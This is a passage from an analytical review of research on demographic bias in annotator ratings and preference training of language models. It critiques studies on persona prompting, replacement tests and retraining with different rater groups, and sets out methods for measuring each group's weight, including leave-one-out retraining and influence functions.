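Alipour and colleagues also ran a regression on individual ratings, which avoids the problem of unequal averages. It predicts whether the model gave exactly the same rating as the person, using only the dataset and the person's gender and ethnicity. Ratings matched exactly about 60 percent of the time, and the gap between Black and White raters is small. If the model matches 60 percent of White raters' ratings, it matches about 58 percent of Black raters' and 56 percent of Asian raters'. Two of the five datasets supply 91 percent of the ratings, so this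 result mostly describes those two.

Alipour and colleagues then added three possible confounds. A text's difficulty is high when its ratings are spread evenly over the scale. A rater's sensitivity is their rank, from least to most offended, among everyone who rated the same text. Within-group agreement is high when a rater's score is close to the average for their gender or ethnic group. The model matched people less often on difficult texts, and more often when they were sensitive or agreed with their group. Adding these variables raised pseudo-$R^2$, a measure of the share of variation explained, from 0.015 to 0.213.

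The three confounds did not produce the whole increase, because the larger model also includes the rating the person gave, and this control has the largest coefficient. Group differences can also be large even when the pseudo-$R^2$ is only 0.015, because a small group contributes little to the total variation even if the model serves it badly. For example, if 8 percent of raters belonged to a minority and the model matched them 40 percent of the time, against 60 percent for everyone else, the pseudo-$R^2$ would be about 0.009.

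Whether to adjust for the three variables depends on how each relates to the group difference. Difficulty is a confound when one group received harder texts by chance, because which texts a group receives doesn't depend on its opinions. But a text also counts as difficult if its ratings are widely spread because the groups disagree about it. If every White rater calls a comment harmless and every Black rater calls it very offensive, the regression adjusts for that disagreement as if it were a nuisance, even though such items matter most here.

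Treating sensitivity as a confound is harder to justify. In Occhipinti and colleagues' version of the POPQUORN data, Black raters scored comments as more offensive than the average rater did, by about 5 percent of the scale's length. If that is how the groups differ, adjusting for sensitivity removes part of the difference under study. The adjusted analysis tests whether the model still matches one group more often when Black and White raters were equally offended. It suits a researcher who wants to know whether ethnicity matters beyond a general tendency to take offence, but not one who wants to know whose ratings a model reproduces.

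Within-group agreement also has a technical flaw. When a comment has only one Black rater, that person's rating is the Black average, so their agreement score is perfect by construction. White raters are averaged with several others, so their scores are rarely perfect. This could explain why the gap between Black and White raters grew from about two percentage points to about three when the confounds were added to the regression. If the confounds caused the gap, adding them should have shrunk it. The regression may predict more matches for Black raters because these automatic perfect scores inflate their measured agreement.

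The safest adjustment is to control for the text itself. *Sociodemographic Prompting* does this by giving each text its own baseline, which removes differences due to which texts each rater was assigned without altering the raters' opinions.

### Models that answer as a member of a group

Occhipinti and colleagues compared the full distribution of ratings instead of averages, using the same 0-to-1 closeness score as OpinionQA. They used 43,402 ratings from three tasks: the offensiveness of comments and politeness of emails from POPQUORN, and the intimacy of tweets from another dataset. Of their 23 models, 22 formed pairs, each with one model trained only to continue text and one fine-tuned to follow instructions.

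Most models came closest to White and college-educated raters, and were about equally close to men and women. The gap between the models' correlations with White and Black raters averaged 0.089 for the untuned models and 0.047 for the tuned ones. When Occhipinti and colleagues kept only one rating per group for each text, most of the untuned models' gap disappeared. The tuned models' gap also shrank, but all of them stayed closer to White raters. This is better evidence than the raw correlations that the tuned models really are closer to White raters, though it is weak evidence of how much closer. On offensiveness, the subject of the early disputes, three of the 12 tuned models were not closer to White than to Black raters even before this correction.

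Fine-tuning did not necessarily create the lean. The untuned models spread their ratings almost evenly over the scale, and such ratings cannot clearly match one group better than another, as the comparisons with opinion polls showed. Fine-tuning made the ratings more concentrated and brought them closer to every group's, which may have exposed an existing lean. For age, however, the closest group changed from the oldest raters for untuned models, generally, to the youngest for most tuned ones. Young annotators could have caused this change, but so could the example answers that the models learned to imitate, and the pattern varied from task to task.

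Occhipinti and colleagues also told the models to answer as a person of a given gender, age, ethnicity or education. If a model can reproduce a group's ratings on request, researchers could use it in place of raters who are hard to recruit. The instruction brought the ratings of 10 of the 11 untuned models closer to those of the groups they were imitating. Among the 12 tuned models, five moved closer, two did not change and five moved further away.

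For some groups, the effect was larger than the tuned models' average. On offensiveness, telling a tuned model to answer as a Black person moved its ratings 0.074 further from Black raters' ratings, and telling it to answer as a Black woman moved them 0.087 further from Black women's. The models exaggerated how much the groups differed from the overall average. Black raters scored comments 0.052 above that average on a scale from 0 to 1, but the instruction to answer as a Black person raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but the instruction to answer as a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039.

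The instruction generally helped on politeness because the models had rated emails as much less polite than people did (0.38 against 0.58), and almost any description of a person raised their ratings. The instruction to answer as an Asian person also raised them, even though Asian raters found the emails less polite than average. Only five of 11 descriptions moved the models' ratings in the direction in which the group actually differed. A researcher with too few Black raters therefore can't replace the missing ratings by asking a tuned model to answer as a Black person, and an improved score doesn't prove that the model reflects the group's views.

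### The Ghost Annotator

Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, claim to have found a lean that holds across models and datasets. They tested four small open models (1 to 8 billion parameters) on four datasets about harmful content. For every human rating, they computed a score that is high when the model considers that rating unlikely, and they summarised each annotator by the three quartiles of their scores. The model's own summary comes from its "ghost predictions", the ratings it gave that no human gave to the same text. They ranked annotators by how similar their summaries were to the model's and measured what percentage of each group fell into the most similar quarter. This should be about 25 percent for a group the model leans neither toward nor away from.

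Only one of the datasets had enough raters from different backgrounds for this comparison. When Lai and colleagues built the models' summaries from that dataset, the figures varied by model. For young men from sub-Saharan Africa, the figure was 13 percent with the smallest Llama model and 27 percent with the largest. When they used the other three datasets instead, the figures were nearly the same for all four models. Of ten groups, young men from sub-Saharan Africa had the lowest figure (21 to 22 percent) and women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania had the highest (28 to 29 percent). Lai and colleagues take this uniformity as a sign of a shared bias, which they suggest comes from the text all the models were trained on.

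The uniformity could equally be a product of the method. On the first dataset, the four models' figures for a single group differ by as much as 14 percentage points, while on the other three datasets they never differ by much more than one. That pattern may be due more to how the summaries work than to the models. The effect is also small. The group from sub-Saharan Africa had 169 members, so 21.5 percent is about six people fewer than expected, and chance alone would often produce a shortfall of that size. Lai and colleagues ran randomisation tests on the similarity scores as a whole, but not on this group's share, and they did not test the suggestion about training text.

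### Passing with the pool and failing with a group

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, approach the matter from the practical side: can a model replace one of the human raters without making the ratings less reliable? Their test draws three people's ratings of each text at random and swaps one of them for the model's. It measures agreement before and after with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. After many repetitions with fresh samples, the model passes if agreement fell by less than a set margin in at least 95 percent of them. With panels of three, the margin is

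$$\varepsilon = 0.1\,(1 - R)$$

where $R$ is the agreement among the human raters.

Testing a model against pooled raters favours models that match the largest group. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups with different opinions and found that a model that copied the larger group usually passed, while one that faithfully copied the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool. They therefore recommend testing separately within each group if the aim is to represent all of them.

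They tried this on DICES, in which the same 123 people judged every conversation. Four of the 11 models passed when they pooled the raters: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 3 12B. When they ran the test separately in 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and ethnicity, only Gemma passed in every group. Gemini and Terra failed only among the 22 Latinx raters, and Luna failed in three groups, including that one.

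Omar and colleagues conclude that pooling had hidden a misalignment with Latinx raters. The evidence for that is weak. All the failures were narrow, and a failure means only that the data could not rule out a loss beyond the margin. Thirteen tests also give a model many chances to fail. If the tests were independent and a model had a 90 percent chance of passing each one, it would pass all 13 only about a quarter of the time.

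The test was also easier to pass for some groups than for others. Latinx raters agreed with each other the most ($R = 0.25$) and White raters the least ($R = 0.14$). Under the margin formula, agreement in a Latinx panel must stay above 0.175, or 70 percent of its original level, while agreement in a White panel can fall to 0.054, or 39 percent. A model that rated at random would nearly pass in the White panel, because replacing one of three raters leaves one of the three human pairs intact, which keeps about a third of the agreement, or 0.047. Omar and colleagues themselves advise against using the test where human agreement is below 0.2, as it is for eight of the 13 groups. Gemma's lack of failures is therefore weak evidence that it represents each of those eight groups.

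### What happens on contested items

Alipour and colleagues, Occhipinti and colleagues, and Omar and colleagues all average over every text in their data, including the many on which groups agree. A model can pass Omar and colleagues' test among both women and men by tracking what their ratings have in common, so passing doesn't show whose ratings it follows when they differ. The Ghost Annotator is worse for this purpose because it selects ghost predictions, which are model ratings that no human shares. This excludes every text on which people split and the model gave the same rating as one side.

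Restricting these datasets to contested items would enlarge a real lean, but with so few raters it would also create a false one. Suppose Black and White raters share the same opinion of a comment. Six White raters and one Black rater score it, and by chance the Black rater's score is 1.4 points above the White average, so the comment counts as contested. The best estimate of the shared opinion is the average of all seven scores, which is 0.2 points from the White average and 1.2 points from the Black rater's score. A model that expressed the shared opinion perfectly would therefore appear to side with White raters on this comment and most others like it. Adding more comments would not help, because the error comes from the unequal numbers of raters.

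DICES is better suited to the task. It has 61 men and 62 women, with between 16 and 30 people in each ethnic group, and every rater judged every conversation. Researchers could use half of the raters to identify contested conversations and compare the model with the other half. However, DICES has only 350 conversations, and any two groups may truly differ on only a few of them. A joint regression would use all 350, but its estimates would still be imprecise if the groups' judgments were highly correlated.

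Adding a term to Alipour and colleagues' regression that lets the gap between Black and White raters vary with a text's difficulty could test whether models side with White raters when people disagree. If they do, the gap should be widest on the texts with the most scattered ratings.

### From ratings to answers

Rating a text is a different task from answering a user. A model might give the joke about blind kids the same offensiveness rating as women do and still tell it when a user asks for a joke, or rate it as men do and refuse to tell it because of a company rule. In two of Alipour and colleagues' datasets, people and models were asked whether a post could offend anyone, so they were estimating other people's reactions. Doing this well shows that a model can predict what offends people, but not how much that affects the answers it writes.

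A model may also agree with a group for several reasons. Alipour and colleagues expected models to match sensitive raters because developers train models to discourage offensive content, and the regression supported this expectation. A developer could produce that match with a written rule and no sensitive annotators. Occhipinti and colleagues add that their datasets are public, so the ratings may have been in the models' training data. Since about four-fifths of POPQUORN's sample was White, a model that had memorised the average scores would look closest to White raters, regardless of who supplied the judgments for its preference training.

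## Experiments that change who gives the feedback

Retraining can separate a group's influence on a model from other reasons the model might match the group's judgments. A researcher trains two copies of one base model on the same prompts and answers, with the same settings, but uses ratings from a different group for each copy. Because the base model's tendencies and the developer's rules are the same for both copies, any difference between them beyond the randomness of training must come from the ratings.

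Enns recommended audits and field experiments on smaller decisions because nobody can rerun a legislature with a different electorate. Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model either, so the experiments so far have used small open models.

### Real raters in two countries

Ali and colleagues surveyed 1,095 Americans and Germans, who often disagreed about a model's answers. Each participant rated five answers that an unfiltered model had written in response to prompts about gender. The researchers then trained models on the ratings for toxicity and for emotional awareness, meaning whether an answer recognises and considers the user's feelings.

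For each comparison, the team took equal numbers of ratings from two groups and used direct preference optimisation to train one copy of a model on each group's ratings. They repeated this with seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then scored the models' answers for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as either 0 or 1.

| Raters compared | Quality scored | Difference between the models | p-value |
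|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |
| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
| White minus Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |

Models trained on women's ratings were slightly less toxic than models trained on men's. Training on liberal participants' ratings rather than conservative participants' raised the share of emotionally aware answers by about 5 percentage points, as did training on White participants' ratings rather than Black participants'. Each effect appeared only in the quality that the raters had judged. For example, models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings were about equally emotionally aware.

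These effects are small compared with the effect of training itself. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, about seven times the difference between women's and men's ratings. So most of what the models learned about toxicity seems common to both groups.

Men rated the answers as less toxic than women did, but that alone would not produce different models. Direct preference optimisation learns from which of two answers people rated better. If men had scored every answer half a point less toxic, the better answer in each pair would have been the same. Unless the difference between the models is due to chance, women and men must also have ranked some answers differently.

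The p-values understate the role of chance because they reflect how consistent each effect was across seven models that all learned from the same ratings. If the women in this sample happened to be stricter than women in general, all seven models would show it. The ethnic comparison is the most vulnerable because only 138 participants were Black, so each side had at most 690 ratings, and the two sides partly covered different answers. A better test would shuffle the group labels among participants, retrain the models, and count how often a random split produces an effect as large as the real one.

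The models' scores on 1,000 general-knowledge questions give a rough idea of the noise, since the ratings had nothing to do with general knowledge. The two copies of a model differed by 1.1 to 1.6 percentage points on average, depending on the comparison, and the differences had no consistent direction. The effects in the table are larger and more consistent, which is some evidence that they aren't just noise, although toxicity scores may not be as noisy or as stable as general-knowledge scores.

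Agreement within each group was low. Krippendorff's alpha for the toxicity ratings was 0.38 among women and among men, and ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A model trained on women's ratings therefore follows an average that many women would disagree with. Low agreement makes a real difference between groups harder to detect, so it doesn't undermine the experiment, but a different sample of women could have produced a noticeably different model.

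Using GPT-4o mini as the scorer is a more serious weakness. Two experts scored 50 of the answers as a check and agreed with its scores 85 percent of the time. Random mistakes would mostly make differences between models look smaller. If 15 percent of the yes-or-no scores were wrong, equally often in each direction, a true difference of 7 points would appear as about 5. But mistakes that depend on an answer's style could create a difference where none exists. If GPT-4o mini missed emotional awareness in 5 percent more of the answers from models trained on Black participants' ratings, that alone would explain the ethnic effect.

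This is plausible because Black participants had judged the original answers to be more emotionally aware than White participants did, so the two groups may look for different things. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that changing the raters changes the model. It doesn't show that one group's model is better, or that either group would prefer the model trained on its own ratings. New raters from both groups could test this by comparing the two models' answers.

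### The effect of how developers handle disagreement

Ali and colleagues also kept the raters the same and changed what they did when people disagreed about an answer.

| Method | Change in toxicity score from training |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Pick one rating at random | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

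Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote made a difference of 0.084, more than twice the gap between women's and men's ratings. Reducing the five-point scale to two points weakened the effect from 0.242 to 0.198.

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, which majority voting discards. Raters were unanimous on only about 260 of the 1,761 answers. Averaging the ratings worked better than majority voting, and the amount of data cannot explain the difference because both methods leave one label per answer. Keeping all 5,475 ratings worked only slightly better than averaging, and part of its advantage over majority voting may reflect the larger amount of data.

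A more likely explanation is that the votes often had no majority. Each answer had about three raters using a five-point scale, so they could easily give three different ratings, and the team broke ties at random. That would explain why majority voting did little better than picking one rating at random. The result is a good reason not to use majority voting with three raters and a five-point scale, but it is weaker evidence about majority rule in general.

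The toxicity score also doesn't show whose ratings the models followed. In theory, majority voting can change how much each group's ratings count. Checking this would require comparing each method's models against women's ratings and against men's.

### Simulated Democrats and Republicans

In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) replaced real raters with simulated ones based on OpinionQA, a collection of Pew polls. They took the 500 questions on which Democrats and Republicans differed most and had a base model write eight answers to each. For each question, 50 simulated users then preferred the answer most popular in their party and rejected the least popular.

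For one copy of the model, 90 percent of the users were Democrats and 10 percent were Republicans, and the other copy had the opposite mix. Both copies learned from the same questions and candidate answers, so the two training sets were better matched than those of Ali and colleagues.

The team tested the copies on 160 other questions that divide the parties and repeated the experiment five times for each base model. On average, the two copies chose different answers on 40.9 percent of questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20.6 percent for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1 percent for Mistral-7B. In all 15 runs, the copy with mostly Democratic users gave answers that were, on average, relatively more popular with Democrats. If the direction were random, all five runs for a given base model would agree with the training one time in 32.

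These percentages don't estimate what real feedback would do, because the simulated users were much more uniform than real people. If 55 percent of Republicans chose the party's most popular option, every simulated Republican preferred it. The percentages also depended on the strength of training. With a third of the learning rate and one pass through the data instead of two, the copies differed on only 3.1 percent of questions for Qwen and 3.8 percent for Mistral.

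The figures also include some noise, because two copies of the model trained on the same audience would not give identical answers. The main experiment has no such pair to show how large this noise is. Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge this and rely more on the direction of the differences, since random variation would not favour the expected party in every run.

A smaller experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B partly fills the gap. The team replaced a growing share of each copy's users with users drawn from the whole survey population. The middle column below is derived from the 90/10 split.

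| Users from the shared population | Gap in the Democratic share of users | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 points | 31.9% |
| 25% | 60 points | 21.3% |
| 50% | 40 points | 16.9% |
| 75% | 20 points | 10.0% |
| 100% | 0 points | 3.8% |

The models' disagreement falls roughly linearly as their audiences become more alike. The last row is close to the missing control, because the two copies had separate samples of users from the same population. It suggests that noise accounts for only a small part of the 31.9 percent, at least for this model.

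Each row comes from a single run, however. Another of the team's experiments used the top row's settings with a different random seed and got 26.9 percent. The change from one row to the next could therefore be off by several points, but the overall fall is too large for noise of that size to explain.

The other experiment varied the number of users per question and kept the party mix the same. With 10, 20 and 50 users, the copies differed on 20.6, 26.9 and 32.9 percent of questions, respectively. More users meant more training examples, which moved each copy further from the base model. Two developers whose raters have the same make-up could therefore get models that follow those raters to different degrees.

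### Influence on topics a group never rated

Törnberg and colleagues then removed whole topics from training, such as economic policy or foreign policy, and tested the copies only on the missing topic. The Qwen copies still differed on 39.8 percent of questions with one prompt format and 33.7 percent with another, and the differences matched the parties in every run. Mistral's differences matched the parties consistently only on economic policy and welfare, and the direction of GPT-OSS's differences varied with the topic and the prompt. Some topics had few test questions, and foreign policy had only eight.

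In at least some models, a group's ratings on one topic can therefore change answers on another. Women who rate mostly medical questions may still somewhat influence a model's jokes, and a developer who counts ratings separately for each topic could miss this.

A single model can also learn to follow both parties. When the team trained models on a balanced mix of users and stated each user's party in the prompt, Mistral gave Democrats and Republicans different answers on 19 to 24 percent of test questions, compared with only 3 to 4 percent for Qwen. The team did one run per model, so the difference between them is tentative.

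Developers may not fully control the mix of people who rate their models. In a companion experiment with 1,884 Americans, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to choose Claude, and Republicans were more likely to choose Grok, even when participants were paid for accurate answers. If each company trained on its own users' feedback, these choices would change how much each party influenced each model. In simulations by Törnberg and colleagues, small initial differences between models grew through this process when users cared enough about political fit and the models responded strongly enough to feedback. The differences mostly did not grow when all models learned from pooled feedback. The team has not tested whether real users would notice the differences its training produced and switch models because of them.

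### Measuring a group's weight in a mixed pool

Training a model on one group's ratings alone does not show how much weight that group has when several groups rate together. A group that supplies all the ratings has all the weight under any method, so single-group models look the same across methods, even if the methods treat a mixed pool very differently.

Suppose again that group A prefers answer 1 with probability 0.9 and group B with probability 0.2, that the base model is equally likely to give either answer, and that $\tau = 1$. The table shows how often the trained model would give answer 1 under three methods.

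| Group A's share of the ratings | Pool all ratings | Give each group half the weight | Use only the larger group's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% | 34% | 55% | 20% |
| 40% | 48% | 55% | 20% |
| 60% | 62% | 55% | 90% |
| 80% | 76% | 55% | 90% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The top and bottom rows are the single-group models, and they are identical for all three methods. Only the mixed pools distinguish them. A researcher could therefore vary each group's share in steps:

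1. Have both groups rate the same items, with enough ratings for either group to fill the training set alone.
2. Build training sets of one fixed size in which group A's share rises from 0 to 100 percent, for example in steps of 10 points.
3. Train several models at each step from the same base model, with a fresh draw of raters and a new random seed each time.
4. Measure how often each model gives the first answer on items that were not in the training data.
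5. Work out where each mixed model lies between the two single-group models.

For the last step, write $M_s$ for how often the model gives the first answer when group A supplies a share $s$ of the ratings. The model's position is

$$\frac{\operatorname{logit}(M_s) - \operatorname{logit}(M_0)}{\operatorname{logit}(M_1) - \operatorname{logit}(M_0)}$$

which is 0 if the model behaves as if only group B had rated and 1 if it behaves as if only group A had. In the theory of penalised training, the base model's leaning and $\tau$ both cancel out of this ratio. With pooled ratings and a 60 percent share for group A, the position in the example is 0.52. It is below 0.60 because pooling gives less weight to group A's firmer views.

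When the groups agree on an item, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio is unstable. The researcher can avoid this by plotting the numerator against the denominator for all the items and fitting one line. The numerator and denominator should use separate training runs for $M_0$, because an error in a shared run would affect both and bias the slope.

Plotting the position against the share would show how a developer's method weights the groups. A line close to the diagonal would mean that each group's weight is roughly proportional to its number of ratings, and a sudden jump near 50 percent would mean that the model follows the larger group. The experiment could also test how well the joint regression works for outsiders. A researcher who didn't know the shares would use it to estimate each group's weight from the finished models' answers, then compare the estimates with the true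 shares.

With 11 steps and five models per step, this takes 55 training runs. That is feasible for small models or for reward models, but not for the largest language models.

*SharedRep-RLHF* includes a partial version of this experiment. It simulated a majority that liked positive film reviews and a minority that liked short ones, and varied the minority's share of the ratings from 1 to 20 percent. The training aimed to maximise the worst-off group's reward, but the minority still did much worse than the majority until it supplied about 20 percent of the ratings, because smaller shares contained too few ratings to learn its preferences reliably.

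Pooling also served such a minority badly. *MaxMin-RLHF* reports that, in an earlier experiment with the same kinds of simulated groups, a model trained on pooled preferences wrote positive reviews but ignored length, even though a review can be both positive and short.

### Leaving one group out

A developer who only wants to know the groups' weights in one existing pool can use fewer training runs: one on the full pool, one without group A, and one without group B. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect of a set of training examples this way, as the change in some measured quantity after retraining without them.

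In the example, suppose group A supplies 60 percent of the pooled ratings and $\tau = 1$. The model trained on the full pool gives answer 1 in 62 percent of cases. Without group A, the figure drops by 42 points to 20 percent, and without group B it rises by 28 points to 90 percent. The ratio of 42 to 28 is 1.5, the same as the ratio of the number of ratings from group A to the number from group B. If the developer had given the groups equal weight, each removal would have changed the figure by 35 points.

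Strong optimisation can hide this ratio, just as it can shrink the slopes in a regression. With $\tau = 0.1$, removing group B raises the figure only from about 99 to nearly 100 percent. The developer can avoid this problem by measuring the change in the reward model, converting the difference between the two answers' scores back into a probability. This gives 62, 20 and 90 percent whatever the value of $\tau$.

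Removing a group also shrinks the training set and may leave some topics with no ratings. If only women rated the medical questions, a model trained without their ratings would get worse at medicine for reasons unrelated to women's preferences. The developer can instead keep every comparison and replace women's choices with those of men who judged the same pairs. This method is closer to the definition of influence because only the judgments change.

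### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions are a cheaper way to predict what retraining would do. During training, each comparison pulls the model's parameters in some direction, and training ends when the pulls balance. Removing some comparisons upsets the balance, and the parameters shift until the remaining pulls balance again. For a set $S$ of comparisons, the standard estimate of the effect is

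$$f(\hat\theta_{-S}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, \nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \sum_{i \in S} \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the trained parameters, $\hat\theta_{-S}$ is the parameters after retraining without $S$, and $N$ is the total number of comparisons. The gradient $\nabla \ell_i$ is the pull of comparison $i$. The matrix $H$ measures how strongly the training data as a whole resist a parameter shift in each direction, and $\nabla f$ measures how the quantity of interest, $f$, responds to a shift. The developer can compute the gradients and $H$ from the trained model without retraining it.

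In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 15,000 human comparisons. They switched 6.6 percent of the choices to favour the longer answer, then looked for the comparisons that made the reward model worse at predicting choices in a separate set where people had preferred short, helpful answers. The method scored a switched comparison as more harmful than an unswitched one 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For choices switched to favour flattering answers, the figure was 71 percent.

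The method also found problems in the original data. People judged 47 of the 100 comparisons it rated most harmful to be mislabelled, compared with 13 in a random 100.

A developer could adapt Min and colleagues' method to demographic groups, which they did not study, by using women's choices as the separate set and adding up the scores of men's comparisons. The total would estimate how much men's ratings help or hinder the reward model in predicting women's choices. The separate set has to resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues took it from another dataset, the figure for length fell from 80 to 62 percent.

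The same tool could also remove a group's influence. The calculation doesn't distinguish between someone who carelessly picks the longer answer and someone who really prefers it. If older raters liked longer answers, deleting the most "harmful" comparisons would remove those raters' preferences.

Finding suspicious comparisons is also easier than estimating how much a whole group matters. Min and colleagues did not compare their estimates with exact influence, which they consider infeasible to compute for large language models. Tests on smaller models have given mixed results. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) reports that influence estimates correlated well with the actual effects of removing groups of examples, though the errors could be large. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019)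 reports no significant correlation for deep neural networks. For language models, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports poor performance in most settings.

Heo and colleagues attribute part of the error to similar examples. If 100 raters make the same choice, removing one changes little because the other 99 remain, but removing all 100 can change a great deal. Adding up the 100 individual effects therefore underestimates the total, and the same problem arises with an annotator group that has shared tastes. In tests on six combinations of small models and datasets, the correlation between the simple sums and the results of retraining ranged from strong to almost none. Correcting for interactions between examples gave the highest correlation in all six. But these were rank correlations, which measure whether the method puts many sets of examples in the right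 order, and comparing two annotator groups requires the sizes of their effects.

With exactly two groups, the standard estimate has a more basic fault. When training has reached its optimum, all the pulls add up to zero, so group A's total pull is equal and opposite to group B's. The estimated effect of removing either group is therefore the same size, whatever their weights. In the example, the reward model's lead for answer 1 is predicted to fall by 0.71 without group A and rise by 0.71 without group B. The actual changes after retraining would be a fall of 1.88 and a rise of 1.71. The correction by Heo and colleagues can't recover the weights either, because it adds the same amount to both estimates.

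Estimating the effect of changing judgments, rather than removing them, avoids this fault. Switching one choice from answer 2 to answer 1 changes the total pull by the same amount, whoever made the choice. Group A supplied 1.5 times as many ratings as group B, so raising its support for answer 1 by one percentage point switches 1.5 times as many choices as the same increase in group B. The estimated effects therefore have the correct ratio of 1.5. Influence functions should also be most accurate for such small changes. A developer could first check the estimates against retraining on a small reward model, then use the method on a model too large to retrain repeatedly.
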